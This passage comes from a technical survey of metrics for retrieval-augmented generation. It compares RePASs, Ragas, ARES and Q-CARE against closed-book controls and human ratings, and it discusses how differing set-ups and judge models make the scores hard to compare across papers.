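The contradiction score caused more trouble when Deußer and colleagues moved from rulebooks to court judgments. They used Open Australian LegalQA, whose questions typically name a case or legal instrument and ask what it provides. Their retriever had the right passage in its top ten for 92% of these questions. Qwen's results improved on two of the three parts of the metric, but its composite fell:

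| Qwen, prompted with passages | $E_s$ | $C_s$ | $OC_s$ | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADGM rulebooks | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.301 | 0.668 |
| Australian case law | 0.964 | 0.414 | 0.377 | 0.642 |

The likely cause is that judgments include arguments the court rejected. For example, the sentence "The lease ended when the tenant stopped paying rent" might be part of a landlord's failed argument. A correct answer would say that the lease did not end then, and it would lose points for contradicting that sentence. Deußer and colleagues therefore advise against comparing the Australian scores with those on ObliQA.

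Coverage is also less meaningful here, because judgments rarely state their conclusions as obligations. Fine-tuning on ADGM questions had taught Gemma-2-2B to give terse answers in the style of a rulebook, and it covered only 1.3% of what the extractor marked in the Australian passages. Its $E_s$ was still 0.940, slightly higher than before fine-tuning.

Teuken was the only model whose fine-tuning on ADGM questions also raised its composite on case law, from 0.559 to 0.586. Almost all of the gain came from a lower contradiction score ($C_s$). Deußer and colleagues infer that Teuken had learned not to make unsupported claims. Their closed-book test makes this doubtful, because Teuken's $C_s$ on ObliQA also fell when it had no passages and could only write in general terms. A lower $C_s$ may mean that the answers are more accurate or only that they contain fewer specific claims.

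A support metric that works well on one kind of text can fail on another. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compared eight automatic scorers with human judgements of whether the cited evidence supported a sentence. On one dataset of short claims, an NLI model scored best, with an AUROC of 0.90. On another dataset, with long answers, its AUROC was 0.53, close to guessing, while BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words, reached 0.91. Length alone doesn't explain the failure, because the same NLI model scored best on a third dataset that also had long answers. Ding and colleagues recommend validating a metric on the data where it will be used.

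### Comparing RePASs scores across papers

The closed-book results also raise doubts about comparing RePASs scores from different papers. Qwen had an $E_s$ of 0.883 without passages, while Gokhan and colleagues measured 0.764 for the ADGM experts, who mostly quoted the rules. If the two figures were on the same scale, answers that a small model wrote from memory would be better supported by the rulebooks than answers from the regulator's experts.

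Gokhan and colleagues scored the same system, GPT-4 with BM25 passages, at 0.583 in the first version of their paper and 0.466 in the second. Coverage was almost the same, but entailment fell from 0.769 to 0.308 and contradiction from 0.238 to 0.123. They don't mention the earlier figures in the second version's discussion of the results.

This change can reverse a conclusion. Rayo, de la Rosa and Garrido (2025), in *A Hybrid Approach to Information Retrieval and Answer Generation for Regulatory Texts*, combined BM25 with a fine-tuned retriever and compared three language models on ObliQA. They used a baseline of 0.58, in line with the first version. Their best system, which used GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored 0.57, and they concluded that its entailment needed work. The same system would beat the second version's baseline by about 0.10, with nearly twice the entailment score.

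| Answers, all written with passages | $E_s$ | $C_s$ | $OC_s$ | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gokhan and colleagues, GPT-4, first version | 0.769 | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.583 |
| Gokhan and colleagues, GPT-4, second version | 0.308 | 0.123 | 0.214 | 0.466 |
| Malviya and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.215 | 0.091 | 0.129 | 0.41 |
| Rayo and colleagues, Llama 3.1 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Rayo and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
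| Deußer and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.301 | 0.668 |

The two Llama rows have similar composites, but one contradiction score is five times the other.

The set-ups differ in at least a few ways. Deußer and colleagues used their own division of ObliQA, sampled 150 validation questions, compressed the models to 4-bit precision and capped answers at 512 tokens. Malviya and colleagues used the published data, removed passages of fewer than ten tokens and took their prompt from Gokhan and colleagues. Rayo and colleagues wrote their own prompt, used the three answers with the highest RePASs as examples in it, and set stricter cut-offs for passages. The choice of NLI models doesn't seem to explain the gap between GPT-4's 0.308 and Qwen's 0.894, because both papers name the same two. No paper changes these factors one at a time, so the effect of each is unknown.

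Even within one paper, a closed-book run makes RePASs scores easier to interpret. In Deußer and colleagues' set-up, a system must score above about 0.66 to beat a 7B model answering without passages. Gemma-2-2B scored 0.594 with passages. The other papers in the table report no closed-book score, so it is hard to tell whether a score of 0.41 or 0.57 reflects any benefit from retrieval.

### Closed-book tests of other metrics

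Other closed-book tests have produced very different results, partly because the scores depend on what the answers are compared against. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini answer 250 biomedical questions with five kinds of retrieval and with none. They measured faithfulness with DeepEval, a library of metrics that use an LLM judge. Faithfulness was between 0.893 and 0.902 with retrieval and 0.978 without. Bal and Puhan explain that DeepEval scored the closed-book answers against an empty context, so there was nothing for the answers to contradict.

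*Capturing Design Intent Before The Code* (2026), which presents a system for writing software design documents, got the opposite result with another library, *Ragas*. Faithfulness was 0.007 for the baseline and 0.974 with retrieval. This may be because a judge looking for support fails every claim when there is no relevant text, while a judge looking for contradictions passes every claim. *CUE-R* (2026) defines its grounding score as the share of the passages used by the model that come from the right documents, and sets it to zero if the model used none. Deußer and colleagues score closed-book answers against the retrieved passages, which is more informative than using an empty context because both sets of answers are tested in the same way.

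The wording of the prompt also affects scores without passages. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) tested six models with the supplied facts replaced by a note that none were available. When told to use only the supplied facts, the models had an average F1 of 0.035 against the correct answers, compared with 0.299 on the same questions under a more permissive prompt. The models could answer many more of the questions than the strict prompt allowed, so a closed-book test with a strict prompt exaggerates the benefit of retrieval.

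This may have happened in Bal and Puhan's test. They report that answer relevancy, DeepEval's measure of how directly an answer addresses the question, was at least 0.658 with retrieval and 0.287 without, which they take as confirmation that retrieval is valuable. But in their standard prompt, they instruct the model to reply "Insufficient evidence in provided sources" when the documents fall short. If they used that prompt for the closed-book run as well, the low score may largely reflect refusals. Deußer and colleagues instead asked for a synthesis of every obligation in the supplied passages, and the models evidently wrote full answers even without passages.

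### What equal scores mean

A support metric measures whether the passages support an answer, wherever the model got it, so equal scores with and without passages don't by themselves show that the metric is faulty. If a model had memorised the ADGM rulebooks and stated the right rule, the passages would support its answer, and a sound metric should give it full marks. The result counts against RePASs because the closed-book answers misstated the rules, and the only evidence that they did is Deußer and colleagues' informal reading.

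WikiEval, a dataset described in *RAG-Zeval* (2025), provides firmer evidence of this kind. ChatGPT wrote two answers to each question about 50 Wikipedia pages, one with the page's text and one without, and two people judged which was more faithful to the source. They agreed 95% of the time. A metric can be tested on whether it prefers the answer they chose in each pair, which is a stricter test than comparing averages.

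A large gap between the two settings doesn't prove that a metric is good either. *AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025* reports a score of 0.947 for copied obligations, far above the score of either closed-book model here, but that gap would mostly reflect the copying.

Testing whether retrieval improved the answers, and not only their scores, requires a measure of correctness. *CTRL-RAG* (2026) subtracts a model's accuracy without documents from its accuracy with them and calls the difference "Reference Reliance". This score includes the closed-book control, but it requires reference answers, which reference-free metrics are meant to avoid.

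Even when accuracy improves with retrieval, it can be hard to tell whether retrieval was responsible for the improvement on a single question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, sets two conditions for crediting retrieval: the model could not answer correctly without the evidence, and the evidence changed its answer. A correct citation doesn't show that these conditions hold, because the model may have already known the answer and merely found a source for it. The survey describes a more direct test, CounterMem, which keeps the system fixed and removes the retrieved evidence or replaces it with contradictory evidence.

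The same method could test a support metric. A researcher could change "six years" to "four years" in the complaint rule, leave the answer at "six years", and score the answer again. If the metric is sound, the score would fall sharply. The vague answer, "Firms must keep appropriate records of complaints", should score the same both times, since either version of the rule supports it.

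## Ragas and ARES: language models as extractors and judges

RePASs needs a trained extractor and two NLI models, while Ragas uses prompts to a general-purpose language model. Es and colleagues defined three scores: the answer's faithfulness to the passages, its relevance to the question, and the passages' relevance to the question. They ran all the prompts on GPT-3.5. ARES, which appeared two months later, scores the same three things with trained classifiers and uses a small set of human labels to correct the classifiers' errors.

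### Three scores from prompts

Faithfulness takes two prompts. The first gives the model the question and the answer, and asks it to write one or more statements from each sentence of the answer. The second gives it the statements and the passages, and asks for a short explanation and a yes or no on whether the passages support each statement. If $|S|$ is the number of statements and $|V|$ the number supported, the score is

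$$F = \frac{|V|}{|S|}$$

Answer relevance works backwards. The model reads only the answer and writes $n$ questions that it might be answering. An embedding model then turns the real question $q$ and each generated question $q_i$ into vectors. Their similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is close to 1 when the questions mean much the same:

$$AR = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{sim}(q, q_i)$$

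For context relevance, the model copies out the passage sentences that could help answer the question:

$$CR = \frac{\text{number of extracted sentences}}{\text{number of sentences in the passages}}$$

The officer asks how long a firm must keep the record of a complaint. The system retrieves the six-year rule and the rule about acknowledging complaints within five days. It might answer, "Six years, starting on the day the complaint arrived, and then the firm must destroy it." The model might split this into three statements, about the length of the period, its start and the duty to destroy the record. The passages support the first two, so $F$ is 2/3, or 0.67. If the three generated questions have similarities of 0.92, 0.88 and 0.84 to the officer's question, $AR$ is their mean, 0.88. One of the two retrieved sentences helps answer the question, so $CR$ is 0.5.

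If the answer said "two years" instead, faithfulness would fall to 0.33, but answer relevance would hardly change, because the same questions fit both answers. Es and colleagues designed answer relevance to ignore factual accuracy and to penalise incomplete or redundant answers.

### The test on WikiEval

Es and colleagues tested the scores on WikiEval. For faithfulness, they used its 50 pairs of answers, one written with a Wikipedia page and one without. For answer relevance, they used pairs in which ChatGPT wrote the second answer after being told to answer incompletely. For context relevance, they compared the page's introduction with a version padded with related but less relevant sentences.

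Two annotators picked the better item in each pair. They agreed on 95% of pairs for faithfulness and context relevance, and on about 90% for answer relevance. They settled their disagreements by discussion. The table shows how often each method made the same choice as the annotators. ChatGPT rated each item from 0 to 10 in one baseline and picked the better item in the other.

| Method | Faithfulness | Answer relevance | Context relevance |
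|---|---|---|---|
| Ragas | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Picking the better item | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

Guessing would score 0.50. All three methods used similar models, so the advantage on faithfulness probably comes from splitting the answer and checking the parts.

The faithfulness pairs were easy to judge, though. The pages cover events from after ChatGPT's training data ended, so its answers without the page could be badly wrong. One answer named James Cameron as the director of *Oppenheimer* and Tom Cruise as its lead. The closed-book answers about ADGM's rules were vaguer and more plausible, and WikiEval doesn't show whether Ragas would have caught those.

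Oliva and colleagues object that two annotators are too few to validate a metric. The small number of pairs seems a bigger problem, since the annotators agreed closely. With 50 pairs, the 95% interval around 0.70 is about 0.56 to 0.81, so the test can't establish that Ragas judges context relevance better than a simple rating does.

Es and colleagues found context relevance the hardest of the three to score, because ChatGPT had trouble selecting the essential sentences, especially in long passages. The definition also causes a problem in one of their examples, where the question is when the Chimnabai Clock Tower was completed and whom it was named after. The padded passage gives both facts twice, so the score depends on whether the model extracts the repetitions.

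### What the library computes now

Ragas is also a software library, and its definitions have changed since the paper, though the formula for faithfulness is the same. The library's documentation page, *Faithfulness*, gives the example of an answer that says Einstein was born in Germany on 20 March 1879, when the passage gives 14 March. The statement about Germany passes and the one about the date fails, so the score is 0.5. Developers can now replace the second prompt with a small classifier from Vectara, so that this step again uses a trained model.

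Answer relevance also keeps its formula, with three generated questions by default. In Ragas' *Response Relevancy*, the answer "The first superbowl was held on Jan 15, 1967" scores 0.917 for the question "When was the first super bowl?", so a direct and complete answer can score below 1. According to AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy*, which reproduces the library's logic, the score is zero if the model flags the answer as noncommittal every time it generates a question. "I don't know" then counts as irrelevant even when the passages don't contain the answer.

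Context relevance has changed the most. Ragas' *Nvidia Metrics* describes two prompts that each rate the passages as a whole at 0, 1 or 2. The library halves the ratings and averages them, so only five scores are possible. The developers say this is cheaper and avoids errors in splitting sentences. The change may also alter what the score measures, because in their example two passages get full marks for fully addressing the question together. By that reasoning, the two complaint rules could score 1, although the paper's formula gives them 0.5 because one is irrelevant. The WikiEval result of 0.70 was obtained with the old definition.

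### ARES: judges trained on synthetic answers

*ARES* (Saad-Falcon et al., 2023) argues that fixed, hand-written prompts adapt poorly to new collections of documents. ARES therefore trains its judges on the developer's own passages. The language model FLAN-T5 XXL writes a question and an answer from a passage, guided by a handful of examples. ARES keeps the question only if a search for it returns the original passage as the top result.

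ARES also trains the judges on bad examples. The easy ones include unrelated passages and answers to different questions, and the harder ones include passages from the same document and answers that FLAN-T5 wrote to contradict the passage. ARES then trains three copies of DeBERTa-v3-Large, one for each score. Each copy takes the question, passage and answer as input and outputs yes or no, and the system's score is the share of yes outputs.

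The judges are trained on synthetic data, so they may be wrong about real answers. ARES therefore requires people to label at least 150 examples. They judge existing answers and don't have to write reference answers, but this work still makes ARES less automatic than Ragas. In law, medicine or finance, the labelling may need experts.

### Correcting the judge's estimate

ARES combines the labels and the judge's verdicts through prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Angelopoulos and others introduced in 2023. Let $f$ be the judge's verdict and $y$ the human one, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. There are $N$ answers with only the judge's verdict and $n$ with both. In its basic form, the estimate of the true share is

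$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j)$$

The first term is the judge's average on the unlabelled answers, and the second is its average error on the labelled ones.

Suppose the faithfulness judge passes 80% of 2,000 unlabelled answers. On 200 answers labelled by people, the people pass 140 and the judge passes 156. The judge wrongly passes 24 and wrongly fails 8, so it overstates the pass rate by 16 in 200, or 8 percentage points. Subtracting this from 80% gives a corrected estimate of 72%.

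The margin of error for a 95% interval comes from the variances of the same two terms:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(y-f)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.16}{2000} + \frac{0.154}{200}} \approx 0.057$$

The interval therefore runs from about 66% to 78%. The 200 labels alone would give an estimate of 70%, with a margin of 6.4 points, so this judge adds about as much precision as 48 more labels would. If it had made only 20 errors (18 wrong passes and two wrong fails), the margin would be 4.6 points, about what 380 labels alone would give. The correction removes the judge's bias in either case, but it greatly reduces the labelling needed only when the judge is accurate.

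The correction also assumes that the labelled answers resemble the unlabelled ones. ARES uses one labelled set for all the systems in a comparison. If the judge is accurate on system A but overstates system B's pass rate by 16 percentage points, subtracting the average error of 8 points from both leaves A's score 8 points too low and B's 8 points too high. A judge that is too strict with paraphrases would produce this kind of error when one system quotes its sources and another rewrites them.

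### How well ARES performed

For the main test, Saad-Falcon and colleagues built nine mock systems from each of six datasets by mixing good and bad examples. The share of good examples rose from 70% to 90% in steps of 2.5 points, so the correct ranking was known. With 300 labels, ARES ranked the systems with an average Kendall's tau of 0.92 on both context relevance and answer relevance. Ragas scored 0.87 on context relevance and 0.79 on answer relevance.

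With a shared labelled set, the basic formula shifts every score by the same amount, so it can't change the rankings. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that the correction improved the rankings, but their description of the method doesn't explain how.

They also report that ARES classified context relevance correctly 83% of the time on average, compared with 23% for Ragas. The gap is probably this large because Ragas scores and the labels use different scales. Under the paper's definition, a passage in which one sentence out of five is useful gets 0.2 from Ragas, which looks wrong next to a label of 1. Ragas is unlikely to have ranked the systems as well as it did if it had misjudged three-quarters of the passages.

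The mock systems didn't test faithfulness, because the datasets had no labelled hallucinations. For that, Saad-Falcon and colleagues used two sets of real outputs whose faithfulness people had marked, with 200 labels for each:

| | Dialogue replies | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful, ARES estimate | 47.8% | 83.5% |
| Faithful, human labels | 45.8% | 85.9% |
| Accuracy of the ARES judge | 62.5% | 84.0% |

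Both estimates are within 2.5 points of the truth, but the judge may have contributed little. Marking every news summary as a pass would have been right 85.9% of the time, more often than the judge was. A random sample of 200 labels has a standard error of about 3.5 points for the replies and 2.5 for the summaries, so errors of this size would be normal without ARES. By the basic formula, adding a judge as weak as the one for dialogue would make the confidence interval wider than it would be with the labels alone.

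The number of labels strongly affects tau. On one dataset, tau for context relevance rose from 0.44 with 100 labels to 0.72 with 150 and 1.0 with 400. Using labels from GPT-4 instead of people lowered tau in most settings. The judges transferred fairly well between English question sets, but tau fell to about 0.3 when Saad-Falcon and colleagues applied judges trained on one of these sets to other languages or to code.

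### What splitting fixes and what it leaves

Ragas solves the main problem of sentence-pair NLI by splitting a sentence that combines the five-day rule and the six-year rule into two statements, both of which the passages support. It also checks each statement against all the passages at once, so two passages can together support one statement. The splitting prompt includes the question, so the model can expand "six years" into a full statement about complaint records.

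But faithfulness, like SummaC's score, doesn't measure completeness, and answer relevance only partly makes up for this. If a user asks where France is and what its capital is, a system might answer only that France is in western Europe. The generated questions would then all be about location and match the real question less well. A vague answer can avoid this penalty. From "Firms must handle complaints properly", the model could easily generate "What must a firm do about complaints?", which may be almost exactly what the user asked. Such an answer could score well on both measures without telling the user anything useful.

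Faithfulness can also be high when the retrieved passage is the wrong one. Jurkevicius and Hsu (2026), in *Automated Call for Action*, built a system that reports on pollution incidents at two Dutch coke plants and cites the permit conditions that may apply. Some conditions apply to only one plant, and the wording for the two overlaps. They compared four ways of retrieving conditions for 74 incidents:

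| Retrieval method | Reports citing the other plant's conditions | Faithfulness of the whole report | Context precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector search, three conditions | 29.7% | 0.806 | 0.998 |
| Vector and keyword search | 58.1% | 0.816 | 0.955 |
| The same, reranked | 47.3% | 0.791 | 0.931 |
| Reranked, other plant's conditions last | 0.0% | 0.827 | 0.945 |

Context precision is a newer Ragas score that checks whether relevant passages rank above irrelevant ones. Neither context precision nor faithfulness revealed that the second method cited the wrong plant's conditions in more than half of its reports. When Jurkevicius and Hsu scored the last method's reports again, faithfulness fell from 0.827 to 0.800, a change almost as large as the gap between the best and worst methods. A narrower score, which checked only the legal sections against the permit conditions, rose from 0.577 with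 the second method to 0.653 with the last, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the second method had cited the wrong plant's conditions. Jurkevicius and Hsu found the error because they had labelled the conditions by plant.

### The effect of how statements are split

Faithfulness is a fraction of statements, so it depends on how many statements the model writes. If the model kept the sentence in the Einstein example whole, the score would be 0. If it split the date into a day, a month and a year, three of the four statements would be true and the score would be 0.75, although the answer would still have the wrong birthday.

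Such fine splits are common. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), a language model split more than 10,000 summary sentences into an average of about five claims each. At that rate, one false detail lowers a one-sentence answer's score by only 0.2. Adding true but trivial details can also raise the score, as padding does under SummaC.

The splits are usually accurate. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) had two of its authors check 410 claims. They found that one misstated the original response and 13 made no sense out of context. Three claims were missing. The prompt seems to matter more. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives four splitting models the same prompt because the separate prompts in earlier work had produced gaps of up to 0.14 in its measure of split quality. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) finds that a fixed template of six slots breaks short claims into fragments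 too vague to check. This problem largely disappears when the number of facts can vary.

The best level of detail for splitting an answer into claims may depend on the checker. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that splitting doesn't improve results consistently across checkers and text lengths. The MiniCheck paper likewise reports that splitting hardly changed GPT-4's accuracy. Changing the splitting prompt will therefore probably change the score even if the answers stay the same.

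The score also depends on what the splitter counts as a statement. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested three-part questions when the supplied material covered only some of the parts. A good answer identifies the part it can't answer. In one check, Ragas scored all 20 responses below 1, including the five that Mohammadi had judged free of unsupported claims. It counted "I don't have that information" as unsupported, along with advice and arithmetic on figures from the material. *ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents an R package for Ragas-style scores that treats an abstention as containing no factual statements to check. Admitting that information is missing can therefore lower the score or leave it undefined, depending on the implementation.

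### The choice of judge

The Ragas paper used GPT-3.5, the library's examples use GPT-4o-mini, and developers can choose any model. With a good model, Ragas scores can track human ratings fairly closely. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between two experts' ratings and Ragas scores with GPT-5.1 on 50 examples. But results with one judge don't carry over to another, and changing the judge can change which system looks better.

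Mohammadi's main experiment shows this, using a custom judge prompt instead of Ragas. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered the three-part questions, and two judges scored the same responses. The table gives the share of parts handled correctly. A part counts as correct if the model answered from the material without adding anything, or made no claim where the material had no answer.

| Answers from | Judged by Claude Haiku 4.5 | Judged by Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
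|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 32% |

Haiku's answers look 10 points better (95% interval 1 to 19) when Haiku is the judge, but the two models are indistinguishable when Sonnet is the judge. Sonnet found many more unsupported additions in both models' answers, so the judges differ mainly in that Haiku is more lenient. Many of the disputed cases are small exaggerations, such as turning "most programmes require 6.5" into "the score needed is 6.5". Mohammadi also found these hard to label by hand.

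Haiku may also favour its own answers. Switching the judge from Haiku to Sonnet raised the rate of unsupported additions from 25% to 56% for Haiku's answers, but only from 26% to 41% for Llama's. Mohammadi points out that the two models write differently, which could also explain the gap. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) addresses this by having the model that wrote the answers and other models judge the same answers. Judges caught deliberately induced errors in their own model's answers about as often as other judges did (a difference of 0.5 points, with an interval from −2.7 to +1.7). Self-preference therefore seems a smaller risk here than general leniency.

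Using several judges from different model families could reduce both problems. *Little Brains, Big Feats* (2026) does this, and prefers judges that give low scores to answers known to be wrong. It also considers how well each judge's scores correlate with the average of all the judges, which is weaker evidence because judges can share the same mistakes.

A fixed judge may not be stable either. Developers often set a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to 0, hoping for repeatable results. In Mohammadi's early runs of the answering models at this setting, one case got the same verdicts in nine of ten runs on one day and the opposite result in all three runs six days later. Judges run through the same kind of service could change in the same way, so developers should rescore some old answers before comparing this month's faithfulness score with last month's.

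## Two 2026 studies: library metrics against human ratings

Es and colleagues tested Ragas on 50 Wikipedia pages, using pairs of answers that were often easy to tell apart. Two studies from the summer of 2026 compared scores from Ragas and similar libraries with human judgements on other material, and both found much weaker agreement. One comes from the French telecoms company Orange, which wanted to know which metrics suited a system it was developing. The other comes from researchers presenting their own metric, Q-CARE.

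### A test on a company's own documents

Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, used 96 French questions that Orange employees wrote from 479 internal documents about topics such as offers and customer relations. The employees also wrote reference answers and marked the spans of text that contain them. Fifteen questions have no answer in the documents, so the correct response is "I don't know". For each question, the system retrieved five passages and GPT-3.5 wrote the answer.

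Two employees with expertise in language models then rated every answer on a single scale that combines factual accuracy and relevance:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Factual and relevant, with the right amount of detail |
| 4 | Factual, but lacks useful information or includes too much that is unimportant |
| 3 | Partly correct, or "I don't know" when the reference answer has the information |
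| 2 | Factually incorrect |
| 1 | Off topic |

Their ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.85, and Brabant compared the metrics with the average of the two. The French original, Brabant, in *Évaluation de métriques de RAG dans un contexte applicatif*, plots 20 metrics for answers and 11 for retrieval. Most come from Ragas, DeepEval, Opik (another evaluation library) and RAGChecker, which splits answers into claims and compares them with a reference answer. Brabant describes the main results for answers in words:

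| Metric | Needs a reference answer | Correlation with the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (Ragas, DeepEval) | No | Weak |
| Hallucination (DeepEval, Opik) | No | Weak |
| Moderation (Opik) | No | None |
| METEOR, an older measure of shared wording | Yes | Surprisingly good |
| Precision, recall and F1 (RAGChecker) | Yes | Very strong, especially recall |

Brabant expected the weak results for faithfulness and hallucination, because these metrics don't use the reference answer. If the system retrieves the cancellation terms for the wrong offer and GPT-3.5 reports them accurately, the answer is faithful but deserves a 2. The unanswerable questions may lower the correlation further. People should rate a correct "I don't know" highly, but some versions of Ragas treat it as an unsupported statement. The results therefore show that support was a poor guide to the overall quality of these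 answers, but not that faithfulness scores measure support badly.

Opik also has a "usefulness" metric, which combines several criteria into a general score. It appears in the plot, but Brabant doesn't comment on its results.

### Retrieval scores that predict good answers

Brabant tested the retrieval metrics against recall, the share of the words in the marked spans that the system retrieved. DeepEval's contextual precision had a correlation above 0.5 with recall, and Brabant points out that the metric doesn't use the marked spans. But it isn't reference-free, because its documentation page, *Contextual Precision*, lists an expected answer among the required inputs. DeepEval's contextual recall metric has the same requirement, according to Confident AI's *Contextual Recall*.

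Of the retrieval metrics that Brabant marks as working without reference spans, only two also work without a reference answer. One is a version of Ragas' context precision. The other is DeepEval's contextual relevancy, which takes only the question, the answer and the retrieved passages, according to Confident AI's *Contextual Relevancy*. Brabant doesn't discuss the results for either.

Recall itself correlated only 0.35 with the human ratings of the 96 answers (95% interval about 0.16 to 0.51). When Brabant counted a span as found if the system had retrieved any passage from the same document, the correlation fell to 0.05.

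RAGChecker's claim recall did far better, with a correlation of nearly 0.7. It measures how many of the reference answer's claims appear in the retrieved passages. Brabant doubts that a retrieval metric could predict the ratings so well by measuring retrieval alone, and suggests that claim recall partly reflects how easy each question is.

The study's main limitation is that it includes only one RAG system. Easy questions tend to get good answers, so a metric that estimated how easy each question was, without using the answer, would correlate with the ratings. But it couldn't help anyone choose between two systems, because both would get the same score on every question. Brabant recommends including at least two systems and comparing their answers to the same question.

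Claim recall may also have done well because it measures retrieval better. Brabant's recall identifies words by their position in the documents, so it gives no credit to a system that finds the same fact in a different document. Claim recall does, and a company's documents probably repeat many facts.

Brabant argues that the study can still rule out metrics, because a metric that correlates poorly with the ratings isn't measuring what the raters judged. On this evidence, Orange shouldn't use a faithfulness score to measure overall answer quality. It could still use one to find unsupported statements, which nobody labelled in this study.

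### How Q-CARE scores an answer

In *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability*, Choi, Yun and colleagues (2026) try to measure completeness without a reference answer. Q-CARE takes its list of required content from the question, whereas RePASs takes it from the retrieved passages.

A language model splits the question into sub-questions and the answer into claims. A simple question stays whole. The model then checks which claims are relevant to each sub-question, whether those claims together fully answer it, and whether any retrieved passage supports each claim. The three scores for the answer are:

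$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\text{sub-questions fully answered}}{\text{all sub-questions}}$$

$$\text{Conciseness} = \frac{\text{claims that help answer those sub-questions}}{\text{all claims}}$$

$$\text{Verifiableness} = \frac{\text{claims supported by a passage}}{\text{all claims}}$$

Suppose the compliance officer asks how long a firm must keep a complaint record, and the system retrieves the six-year rule and the five-day rule about acknowledging complaints. If each rule counts as one claim and the model makes every check correctly, four possible answers score as follows:

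| Answer | Completeness | Conciseness | Verifiableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Six years" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both rules, copied | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| "Firms must keep appropriate records of complaints" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Two years" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Unlike RePASs, these scores rank the short correct answer above both the copied passages and the vague answer. The last row shows that completeness alone doesn't detect a wrong answer. Verifiableness also has a version of the sentence-fusion problem, because the model checks each claim against one passage at a time.

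The sub-questions can also cover more than the user asked. In one of Choi and colleagues' examples, the question is whether combining two blood tests improves the early detection of prostate cancer. The model splits it into three sub-questions: how well the first test works alone, how well the second does, and whether combining them helps. An answer that dealt only with the combination would score 1/3 for completeness, although many readers would consider it complete.

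### Q-CARE against its rivals

To test the metric, Choi and colleagues took 320 questions from eight datasets, half close-ended (with one definite answer) and half open-ended. Eight language models answered each question from ten passages retrieved by BM25, giving 2,560 answers. GPT-5 split the questions and answers, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, then made the checks that Q-CARE assigns to a language model. Three workers labelled each item, and the majority label was used. Agreement was high, with Fleiss' kappa (kappa for more than two raters) between 0.80 and 0.89.

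The table gives Pearson correlations between each metric and the human scores, with close-ended questions before the slash and open-ended ones after it. All the metrics used the same language model, Qwen3-30B.

| Metric | Completeness | Conciseness | Verifiableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ragas | 0.44 / 0.28 | – | 0.31 / 0.14 |
| DoRAG | 0.28 / 0.23 | – | – |
| RAGEval | 0.27 / 0.13 | – | 0.22 / 0.05 |
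| RAGChecker | 0.42 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.20 | 0.28 / 0.56 |
| Q-CARE | 0.52 / 0.47 | 0.47 / 0.36 | 0.40 / 0.69 |

Ragas, DoRAG and Q-CARE need no references, while RAGEval and RAGChecker use reference answers or passages for at least some of their scores. RAGChecker's completeness score fell from 0.42 to 0.17 on open-ended questions, where a single reference answer can't contain everything a good answer might include. Its faithfulness score compares the answer only with the retrieved passages, so the 0.56 is for a reference-free score.

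Q-CARE ranks first in every column, but Choi and colleagues were testing their own metric, and the study's design favours it. The workers labelled small items instead of rating how complete or well supported each answer was, and Choi and colleagues turned those labels into scores with Q-CARE's own formulas. The table therefore shows how closely each metric matches a version of Q-CARE that uses human labels instead of a language model's.

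The competing metrics were built to measure slightly different things. Choi and colleagues matched Ragas' answer relevance with completeness and its faithfulness with verifiableness. Answer relevance compares the user's question with questions generated from the answer and never counts sub-questions, so its correlation of 0.44 with completeness is fairly good. For faithfulness, Ragas checks each statement against all the passages together, so it can pass a claim that needs two of them, but human annotators would label that claim unsupported. This may partly explain its low correlation with verifiableness, but Choi and colleagues don't examine why Ragas reached only 0.14 on open-ended questions while RAGChecker reached 0.56.

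The choice of language model matters as much as the choice of metric. For completeness on open-ended questions, Q-CARE's correlation was 0.47 with Qwen3-30B, 0.31 with Llama 3.3 70B, 0.23 with GPT-5-mini and 0.11 with Llama 3.1 8B. Ragas reached 0.28 with Qwen3-30B, so Q-CARE's advantage on this score could disappear if a developer used GPT-5-mini for both. Choi and colleagues report no results for the other metrics with any other model.

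Choi and colleagues also ran Q-CARE on MTRAG, a benchmark of conversations whose human ratings of faithfulness and completeness were not made with Q-CARE's method. This is a fairer test, and Q-CARE still did well. With Qwen3-30B, its rank correlations with the ratings were 0.56 to 0.73 for faithfulness and 0.36 to 0.68 for completeness. They report that Q-CARE beat all six existing metrics on three of the four datasets for both ratings, but that count uses the better of two language models for each dataset. With Qwen3-30B alone, Q-CARE came first on two of the four for each rating.

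### The ragR study and its near-perfect answers

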